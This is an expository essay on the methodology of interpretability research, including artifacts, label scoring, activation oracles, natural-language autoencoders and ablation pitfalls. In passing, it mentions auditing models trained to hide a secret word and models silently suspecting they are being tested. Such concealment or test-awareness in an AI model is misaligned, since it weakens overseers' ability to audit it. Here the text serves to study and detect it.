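Hacking's answer to the problem of artifacts comes from his own time in a laboratory. An electron microscope showed small dots, called *dense bodies*, in blood platelets, and his mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. Researchers there put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, stained them and looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew that he had been wrong.

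An electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope uses light that the specimen emits. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes produced identical patterns that were both artifacts. Suppose each image had ten dots, placed at random in ten of 100 possible positions. There are about 17 trillion such arrangements, so two unrelated images would have about a 1 in 17 trillion chance of matching.

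The calculation holds only if the two sets of dots are unrelated. If a chemical had created the dots before the slices reached either microscope, the images would match every time. Skaer's two microscopes examined the same slices, so the matching images ruled out an artifact of the electron microscope but not one from an earlier step. Two microscopes could likewise have shown matching mesosomes if the slices already contained them.

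Philosophers have argued over what mesosomes imply for *robustness*, their term for reasoning from agreement between methods. *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) reports the historian Nicolas Rasmussen's objection that microscopists prepared specimens in a variety of ways for 15 years and took the results as support for mesosomes. Rasmussen concludes that if agreement between methods can support an artifact for that long, it isn't a reliable test of what is real. Culp defends robustness, but Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects her account and argues that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", trusting a result because they had grounds to trust the process that produced it.

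Nanninga's experiment fits Hudson's account better, because Nanninga changed one step and found that mesosomes depended on it, rather than counting the methods for and against them. Still, he needed freeze-fracturing to do this, because it worked without the suspect step. Agreement between methods is useful when they don't share the step that might be at fault, and the number of methods matters much less.

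In *Deciding on the Data* (1995), Bechtel argues that scientists' overriding question about new data is whether they are informative about nature or an artifact of the procedure. In his work on cell biology, he describes how researchers judge a technique they don't yet understand. They check whether it gives definite and repeatable results, whether those results agree with results from other techniques, and whether they fit a plausible theory. Mesosomes, later judged to be artifacts, did well on all three for years, so the criteria seem to describe how scientists come to trust an instrument without guaranteeing that they are right to. Scientists can also mistake a real structure for an artifact. In 1949, George Palade and Albert Claude argued that the Golgi apparatus, a stack of membranes inside cells, was an artifact of preparation, but biologists now accept it as a standard part of the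 cell.

Hacking gives two other grounds for trusting a microscope. The first is that biologists can intervene on what they see. A biologist who pushes a glass needle into a cell and watches fluid come out at the tip has good reason to believe in the part of the cell she has injected. The second is that microscopes can be tested on objects whose structure is already known. Manufacturers make the lettered grids by drawing them large and shrinking them photographically, so when many kinds of microscope show the same letters, nobody can seriously doubt that the microscopes work for objects of that size.

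Researchers can reasonably trust an instrument before they understand how it works. They first thought that a field emission microscope showed the shadows of molecules, and continued to trust its images after learning that they came from diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves. Olah and Jermyn treat a principled understanding of what you are seeing as a sign of good qualitative work. Hacking considers it one of several sources of confidence, and his account allows practice in telling artifacts from real structure to replace it.

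### Descriptive science and exploratory experiments

In *Descriptive Science* (2008), Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, editors of a microbiology journal, discussed why reviewers in biology use "descriptive" as a criticism. They argued that description is essential, especially when a new technology first makes a subject possible to study, but seldom conclusive by itself. Leavitt and Morcos similarly value observation as a source of hypotheses to test.

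Much laboratory work doesn't fit the contrast between describing and testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* contrasts the philosopher Karl Popper's view, that theorists give experimenters definite questions, with the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's account of research on proteins. Rheinberger argues that such research begins with choosing an *experimental system*, a working combination of materials, instruments and procedures. In the 1950s, Paul Zamecnik's laboratory developed a system for making proteins outside living cells to study cancer. In 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA, made of the repeated unit U, to a system of this kind. Nobody had designed the system to decipher the genetic code, but it produced a protein containing only one amino acid, phenylalanine, which revealed the code's first "word".

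The historian Friedrich Steinle uses the term *exploratory experimentation* for work in which researchers systematically vary many conditions to find out which ones matter. They have no established theory to test, and often lack the concepts to state one. In the 1730s, for example, Charles Du Fay rubbed a wide range of materials, recorded which of them attracted or repelled each other, and concluded that there were two kinds of electricity.

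Steinle's idea of exploratory experimentation describes much interpretability research better than "observation" does. Wang and colleagues were running experiments when they patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, even though they had no hypothesis about most of them. Researchers who change one condition at a time can also learn that a result depends on the method, as Nanninga did, which they cannot learn by only collecting more pictures made in the same way.

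### From single neurons to populations

Some descriptive findings pass every test for artifacts and still explain less than their discoverers hoped. Hu and colleagues find this pattern in neuroscience. Early researchers found neurons that responded selectively to a bar at a certain angle, or to a face, and some proposed that the brain represents objects with such cells. Later work on *population codes* examined what many neurons represent together. Researchers then studied how a population's activity changes over time and how other parts of the brain use that activity.

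The face cells were real, and experiments that disrupted or stimulated them showed that they contribute to recognising faces. The mistake was to treat a selective cell as the whole explanation. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still decode the details of a task from population activity after excluding the individually selective neurons. The brain can also carry information without using it. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

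Neuroscientists also had to refine their interventions in brains. When they temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, this immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but when they destroy the region, the singing recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the areas that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own role.

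Comparing interventions can reveal more than either one alone, as a study of mice shows. Neurons on both sides of a mouse's motor cortex become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side might have suggested that that side hardly mattered, much as removing the Name Movers did in GPT-2 small.

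Hu and colleagues argue that research on vision networks has followed a similar path. Researchers first found units that detected objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Interventions showed that some interpretable units do have a function. This failure differs from that of the mesosome because the observations were correct, so checking for artifacts wouldn't have prevented it.

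### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods lead to the right explanation of a brain, because nobody knows what that explanation is. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers already understand. They simulated it down to its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games that it ran as its behaviours.

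Jonas and Kording removed a processor's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing some of them stopped one game while the others still ran. No transistor is specific to a game, however, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each is a small part of a general operation, such as adding or storing numbers, which a particular game may happen to need. Some transistors also seemed tuned to the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in controlling it. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns, picked out some real signals, including the processor's clock. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but didn't produce a meaningful account of how the processor works.

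The result may partly reflect differences between processors and brains. Engineers designed the 6502 so that every program would use the same few thousand parts, whereas brains have regions that specialise in particular tasks. Even so, the result is troubling for interpretability, which relies on similar methods. The patterns and the effects of removing transistors were real, but it was a mistake to infer that a transistor was for a particular game because the game failed without it.

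The processor is a *positive control*, a system known to contain what researchers are looking for. Researchers can use it to identify methods that miss what is there, which is the opposite of the role played by a null model such as the dead salmon. Hacking's lettered grids are positive controls for microscopes, and the artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built from known features are positive controls for interpretability methods.

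### How a network differs from a cell or a brain

A researcher can record every activation in a network exactly, without using anything like osmium tetroxide that could disturb it, and get the same values by repeating the run. She can also copy the network, damage the copy and start again with the original, or replace the weights with random ones. Nanninga needed a new technique to skip one step of the preparation, but a researcher studying a network can often skip a step of her analysis by changing a line of code. She therefore has less excuse than a microscopist of the 1960s for leaving a suspect step untested.

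Artifacts become more likely once a researcher processes the activations. Using a sparse autoencoder is like preparing a specimen for a microscope, and so is choosing the texts. Independent methods are also hard to find. Electron and fluorescence microscopy form images in very different ways, but a probe and a sparse autoencoder may analyse the same activations from the same texts, so they can agree because they share a flaw. The evidence for curve detectors was stronger in this respect, because researchers could read the weights without using any images and could test the neurons on artificial drawings without using feature visualisation.

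Common ancestry also gives biologists a reason to generalise that network researchers often lack. Biologists have determined the genetic code in only a small number of species, but believe it is almost universal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same code is very unlikely to have evolved many times, so species probably inherited it from a common ancestor, and changes to the code are usually harmful. Two networks that start training from different random weights have no common ancestor. If both contain curve detectors, the cause must be something else they share, such as their data or architecture, and a researcher can't assume that a third network will have them too, though she can examine it directly.

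The greatest disadvantage is that nobody knows a network's natural units. Hooke could see the walls of his cells, and engineers could say what each part of the 6502 was for. A network's neurons and attention heads are parts of its design but may not be the units of its computation. Sparse autoencoders don't settle the matter, because the same activity can be divided into features in more than one way, as Hu and colleagues point out. Complete and exact measurements don't solve this problem either. Jonas and Kording had a perfect record of every transistor, but single transistors were still the wrong units for explaining a game.

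## Whether a label fits more than the examples shown

To describe what a unit responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the network and look at the 10 or 20 that activate the unit most strongly. A person or a language model then names what these inputs have in common, such as "song titles". This is quick, but a unit may be active on thousands of inputs, and the top 20 may not resemble the rest.

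### Sensitivity and specificity

In this invented example, a feature is active on 5,000 tokens in a collection of a million. The 20 strongest activations all come from passages about chess, so a researcher labels it "chess". She then checks the other active tokens:

| Activation | Active tokens | Tokens about chess | Share about chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| 4 to 8 | 900 | 702 | 78% |
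| Below 4 | 4,000 | 700 | 17.5% |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% |

The label fits all of the top 20, but 70% of the tokens that activate the feature have nothing to do with chess. Suppose the collection contains 2,000 tokens about chess, so that the feature also misses 500 of them. Two numbers describe how well the label fits:

specificity = tokens that fit and activate / all tokens that activate = 1,500 / 5,000 = 30%

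sensitivity = tokens that fit and activate / all tokens that fit = 1,500 / 2,000 = 75%

Top examples can't reveal low sensitivity, where a unit often fails to activate on inputs that fit its label, because they include only inputs that activated the unit. They reveal low specificity, where the unit also activates on inputs that don't fit the label, only if some of those inputs are among the ones that activate it most strongly.

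These definitions follow *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). In medicine, "specificity" means the share of people without a disease who test negative. The equivalent here is the share of non-chess tokens on which the feature is inactive, 99.6%. That figure looks excellent only because most text isn't about chess.

The importance of the weak activations is debatable. If the average activation in the three rows is 9, 5 and 1, chess accounts for about 54% of the feature's total activation but 30% of its active tokens. Bricken and colleagues consider strong activations more important because they affect the output more, at least in the one-layer transformer studied.

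*Towards Monosemanticity* measured how well several labels fit features in a one-layer transformer, including a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own Unicode ranges, so a program could estimate how likely each token was to be Arabic without anyone reading it. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The Arabic share rose from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5.

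The feature was less sensitive than specific. It missed several instances of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the program's score was 0.74.

Sometimes the program used to test a label was wrong. One feature responded to DNA sequences, which the program defined as strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it missed "TGG AGT" because of the space. In almost all the examples where the feature and the program did not match, the text did contain DNA. A mismatch therefore shows a problem with either the label or the test, and someone has to look at the examples to find out which. Bricken and colleagues had also picked these features because they were easy to check. They could not write a similar program for a label such as "text about fantasy games".

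### One neuron in four datasets

Whether a label fits also depends on where the inputs come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT to find which ones most strongly activated each neuron in a random sample from its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels included descriptions of people taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who used only one of these datasets could have confidently labeled the neuron.

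To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences were for random directions in BERT's activations instead of neurons:

| Sentences shown | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 20 | 3 | 2 |
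| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 4 | 14 | 11 |

On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top ten sentences come from a different cluster in each dataset.

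The neurons did no better than the random directions, which are a null model for the claim that a neuron is a meaningful unit. A clear pattern in the top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron encodes one concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which can expose a label that is too narrow but can't guarantee that a label will fit a new dataset.

### Labels written by language models

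People can't read examples for millions of units, so researchers now often have language models write the labels. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by *simulation*, in which GPT-4 used the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Each test used ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

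In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure specificity, they found text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the label. Sensitivity averaged 64% and specificity 50%. Huang and colleagues call these "precision" and "recall", respectively, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

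Such labels can score well because the test rarely includes the inputs that would expose them. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The mistake will almost always go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues avoided this by generating test sentences from the label itself.

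The labels contained information about their neurons, since labels paired with random neurons had almost no predictive value. But among these 300 labels, simulation score and accuracy on the new test had a correlation of −0.1. All of them had scored at least 0.8, so a label scoring 0.8 could still be better than one scoring 0.3. Huang and colleagues also found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role that their labels implied.

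Newer tests use simpler tasks. In *detection*, a language model uses the label to predict whether a passage activates the unit. In *fuzzing*, which Heap and colleagues used in their comparison with random networks, it checks whether marked tokens fit the label.

Different tests catch different mistakes in a label. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that a label that is too broad does badly when a model uses it to write new examples meant to activate the unit, because many of them won't. A label that is too narrow does badly when a model uses it to recognise known activating examples, because it excludes some of them. A researcher who reports only one of these scores can therefore improve it by making every label narrower (for the first test) or broader (for the second).

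*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures a feature's sensitivity without using a label. A language model is given 15 texts that activate the feature and writes similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate the feature. Some features that looked perfectly interpretable from their examples had low sensitivity. The method assumes that the new texts share whatever property activated the feature, so human evaluators checked whether they do.

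### Whether the scores can be trusted

A score should stay roughly the same if someone repeats the test with different examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for SAE features in two language models. They changed the source of the texts, the random sample of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the wording of the labels. For each change they calculated

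reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A reliability near 1 means each feature keeps its score, and a reliability near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. When only the random sample changed, the reliability of simulation was about zero in both models. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores were much steadier, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

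Detection was the most stable test overall. Rewording a label barely changed detection scores, with a reliability of 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Fuzzing had reliabilities of 0.24 and 0.27, which suggests that its scores depended on a label's wording as well as its meaning. Changing the source of the texts also lowered reliability, but part of that drop may reflect real differences in how features behave, since a feature for computer code should respond differently to Wikipedia text.

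These results matter most when researchers use scores to compare types of SAE. In the smaller model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues compared only three SAEs per model, so a more varied set might have produced larger differences.

A score could be stable without measuring whether the label fits. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined results from fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads a label and judges whether the marked tokens in a passage match it. The results covered 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their scores. The site had cut the activating passages to 17 tokens, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. In the non-activating passages, the middle token was almost never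 marked. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the label, achieved an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over activating and non-activating passages. The language models that had read the labels achieved 0.838.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to guess which version of the code to use. The rule still scored 0.880 with the marks in the non-activating passages placed at random. This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer.

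Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores labels and drops sharply when the labels are shuffled between features. On passages cut at random points, one commercial model's simulation score for 49 features was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score did depend on the labels. Shuffling takes far less compute than retraining an SAE on a random network, but it can't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

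### Free-text descriptions of activations

Some newer tools describe a whole activation in sentences instead of giving one unit a short label. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was favourable or which words came next.

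They then tested the oracles on models with known secrets, which serve as positive controls. In one test, other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading model internals. An auditor who didn't know the word would need some way to recognise the wrong answers, which were about four in five. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that the confidence an oracle states in words gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct. It also cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

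A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no examples with known answers once it has had some initial training on summaries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. The two learn together to make the result match the original:

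score = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect match. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be true. Their NLAs often got the theme right and the details wrong, for example by naming a particular king when the input mentioned only his dynasty. They therefore advise trusting themes and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and they checked important descriptions by other means. In one case, an early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not.

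Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text *identifies* the activation. Suppose the first model names the same king for every passage about a dynasty, though none of the passages mentions him. The second model can learn to turn that name into the right activation, so the false detail improves the score.

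An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. A model favored the true account of an activation in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It did so only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%, when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses mismatched activations to set a chance level for reconstruction. That control can show that a text contains information about its activation, but these results suggest it would do little to reveal a false detail.

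More training doesn't necessarily make descriptions more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested natural language autoencoders on questions with known answers, such as when a passage was written or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. All scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but some then fell, including the one for dating passages, although reconstruction kept improving. The tanh penalty for sparse autoencoders had failed in the same way.

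Bazzani and Mossing also used a language model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise false ones. Applying this reward for the last fifty steps of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague, since vague claims are less likely to be false.

The reward applies only to claims that someone can check against the input. NLAs are most valuable when they reveal something the input doesn't contain, such as an unstated suspicion that the conversation is a test, but these claims are the hardest to verify. For a similar reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false. A description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model's computation was related to dogs.

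### The human judge as an instrument

Automated scores are meant to stand in for human judgement, which is also fallible. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than a person's judgement of interpretability. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, blindly scored 412 groups of examples from 162 features and neurons. To avoid judging them only by their top examples, the team sampled evenly from 11 levels of activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Because Jermyn was the only rater, we can't tell whether a second person would have given similar scores.

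In the BERT study, two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of random sentences, which gives an estimate of how often they saw patterns by accident. On average, each annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Some of these sets may really have shared a topic by chance, but the same can happen when a person labels a unit from ten sentences.

Simple agreement can make raters look more reliable than they are. The two annotators agreed on 82% of the sets for random directions. However, they saw a pattern in about 91% of those sets on average, so two people who answered "yes" at random at that rate would agree about 83% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

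kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is about −0.1 for the random directions, which is no better than chance, and about 0.7 for the neurons. (Both figures assume that the annotators said "yes" equally often.) The low kappa makes the 82% agreement poor evidence of reliability, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were careless, because they had almost no opportunity to agree on "no" for these sets. They were also judging only whether a pattern existed, so they could have agreed while seeing different patterns.

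Researchers can give people a task with a right answer instead of relying on agreement. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people pictures for units in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate the unit more strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic feature visualisations and 92% of the time with real photographs that activated the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. But one of the two new photographs activated the unit strongly and the other barely did, so someone who understood only the unit's strongest activations could have done well.

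### Standards from interviews and fieldwork

Social scientists have long had to judge evidence that depends on one person's observations. Mario Small and Jessica Calarco proposed standards for interviews and fieldwork in a 2022 book, which Anria (2023), in *Qualitative Literacy*, reviews under the book's own title. Five of the six have a close counterpart in labelling a unit:

| Standard | In interviews and fieldwork | In labelling a unit |
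|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Spend enough time with the people studied | Read examples from several datasets and at every level of activation |
| Heterogeneity | Report differing and contradictory accounts | Report the inputs that don't fit the label |
| Palpability | Give concrete details | Print the inputs themselves, including a random sample |
| Follow-up | Pursue surprises | Write new inputs to test the odd cases |
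| Self-awareness | Consider how the researcher affects the data | Rate blind, and state what the rater expected to find |

The sixth standard, *cognitive empathy*, means understanding how the participants see their situation. A neuron has no point of view, so the standard doesn't apply directly. The nearest equivalent is knowing what form the input takes inside the network. For example, the model that Bricken and colleagues studied often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and their feature is active only on the second. A reader who saw only whole characters could mistake this for a failure of sensitivity.

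Heterogeneity may be the most useful of these standards, because published examples of a feature often fit its label perfectly. Hilde van Meegdenburg, who reviewed the book alongside Anria, repeats Small and Calarco's warning that readers should be suspicious when all the evidence confirms the account. She adds that reporting the exceptions makes research more credible.

Anria doubts that exposure always helps, since a researcher can spend a long time in the wrong place. Someone who read thousands of Quora questions would only have become more certain that neuron 221 was about songs. He also objects that the standards concern the quality of the evidence, while readers most need to know whether an explanation is better than its rivals. Interviewers often can't go back and collect the evidence to settle this, but someone labelling a unit usually can, by writing inputs that fit one of two competing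 labels but not the other and running them through the network.

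## Showing that a component does what its description says

Running new inputs through a network can settle which of two labels better predicts when a unit is active. It can't settle what the rest of the network does with that activity. "Layer 8 of GPT-2 small encodes the order of the names", for instance, could mean any of these:

- A researcher can read the order of the names from the layer's activations.
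- The model uses that information when it chooses the next word.
- The layer performs a particular operation, such as working out the order and passing it on to the heads that need it.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next.

### Information that is present but unused

Hu and colleagues cite two experiments on probing. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property doesn't reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

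In some parts of a network, the architecture guarantees that certain information goes unused. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal activations but passes them on through a matrix with only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later in the network, even though a probe can detect information stored there.

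To show that the model uses some information, a researcher has to intervene on that information. A probe's high accuracy doesn't identify which direction to change, because, as Joshi and colleagues note, many probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions.

### Information that is used, but in what way

Experiments on editing facts show that an intervention can succeed even when the description attached to it is wrong. Researchers can change a model's answer to a factual question by slightly editing one weight matrix. Hase and colleagues, whom Makelov and colleagues cite, found that such edits can also work on weights where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit therefore shows that the weights can control the answer, but doesn't show that they stored the original fact.

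Ablation leaves a similar gap, because it can show that a component is needed without showing what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer transformer that reads the tokens A B C A B and should predict C. A *previous-token head* in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about B. An induction head in the second layer uses that information to locate C. Removing either head makes this method fail. A researcher who knew only the results of removing them couldn't tell which head copies the information and which one uses it to locate C.

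To distinguish such roles, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation and deriving predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and which should not. Barez and colleagues describe two tests of this kind. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers swap in activations from an input where the supposed variable has a different value, and check whether the output changes accordingly. In *causal scrubbing*, they swap in activations from inputs that their hypothesis treats as equivalent, and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

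Suppose a researcher thinks that the S-Inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. Sentences with the same positions but unrelated names should then be interchangeable. But by Wang and colleagues' formula (2.31 × position + 0.99 × name), swapping in unrelated names should lower the logit difference by 30%, from 3.30 to 2.31, so the hypothesis should fail the test.

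### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues give formulas for two common causal scores. *Necessity* is the share of the model's performance that is lost when a researcher removes a set of components *S*:

necessity(*S*) = 1 − (average score without *S* / average score of the intact model)

*Sufficiency* is the share that remains when she keeps *S* and removes everything else:

sufficiency(*S*) = average score with only *S* / average score of the intact model

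By these formulas, the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small have a necessity of only about 0.05, and the full 26-head circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87.

The two scores can differ completely, even in a model with two heads. In the redundant version below, each head copies the right name to the output, and either one is enough. In the chain version, head B relies entirely on head A's output.

| Heads removed | Logit difference, redundant heads | Logit difference, heads in a chain |
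|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Each redundant head has a necessity of 1 − 4/4 = 0, although the pair has a necessity of 1. Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Measuring sufficiency corrects this mistake, because either head alone keeps the full score. In the chain, each head is fully necessary but neither is sufficient.

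Removing heads together reveals redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A researcher therefore needs some idea of which heads might compensate for each other's removal.

The scores also depend on what replaces the removed activations and on how performance is measured. If an ablation reduces a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 90% to 50%, the model does no better than guessing, yet the formula gives a necessity of only 0.44. A logit difference has a more natural zero, where the model favors neither answer, but it can become negative, which makes necessity greater than 1.

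A component can be necessary for one task simply because it is necessary for nearly everything. Barez and colleagues therefore add a score for *specificity*:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on all behaviours tested

The score counts every effect as positive, whatever its direction. A component whose removal damages five behaviours equally scores 0.2 for each. Such a low score would have been a useful warning about the "Donkey Kong transistor". Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a circuit's necessity and sufficiency with those of random sets of the same size.

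Reportedly, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, partly because models have many redundant pathways. Readers also need to check what a paper means by "sufficient". Joshi and colleagues call a component sufficient if altering it is enough to shift the output. This is a much weaker claim than saying the component can produce the behaviour alone.

### Self-repair after ablation

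Redundant heads both do their work in the intact model. *Self-repair* is different, because other components change what they do after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. The Backup Name Movers are an example. The measured effect is then

drop in score = contribution of the removed part − compensation by later parts

If a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference and later heads restore 1.8, the researcher sees a drop of only 0.2.

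Rushing and Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components only partly compensate for an ablated head, and that the amount varies from input to input, so there is no standard correction to add to the measured effect of ablation. A better approach is to measure the head's direct effect on the output while holding the later components at their original values. By this measure, the Name Movers in GPT-2 small have a large direct effect, even though removing them has a small effect.

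Self-repair makes necessity a poor measure of what a component contributes. It is also a property of the model that matters to anyone trying to disable a behaviour by removing the component that produces it.

### The subspace-patching illusion

While self-repair can hide a component's contribution, patching can also suggest a contribution that doesn't exist. To test a single feature, researchers often patch only its direction, *v*, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

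patched activation = original activation + (*p*′ − *p*) × *v*

Here *p* is how far the original activation extends along *v*, and *p*′ is the same quantity for the other input. If the model then behaves as if the feature had changed, it seems natural to conclude that *v* carries the feature.

Makelov and colleagues show that this conclusion can be wrong when *v* mixes two unrelated directions. One is *disconnected*, meaning it differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output. The other is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but has about the same value for both inputs. Patching either one alone does nothing, but patching the mixture uses the difference in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

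Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input, *x*:

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight on the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0 | Disconnected |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| 3 | *x* | 1 | Carries the signal |

For an input of 3, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. Patching in the value from an input of 5, along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, adds 1 to each of them. The hidden values become (4, 1, 3) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. An input of 5 would give the same output, but the patch did not change unit 3, which carries the signal.

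They found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, and looked for a direction that carried this information in the MLP of layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. To find the direction, Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name:

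| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% |
| Only the rest of it | 13.5% |

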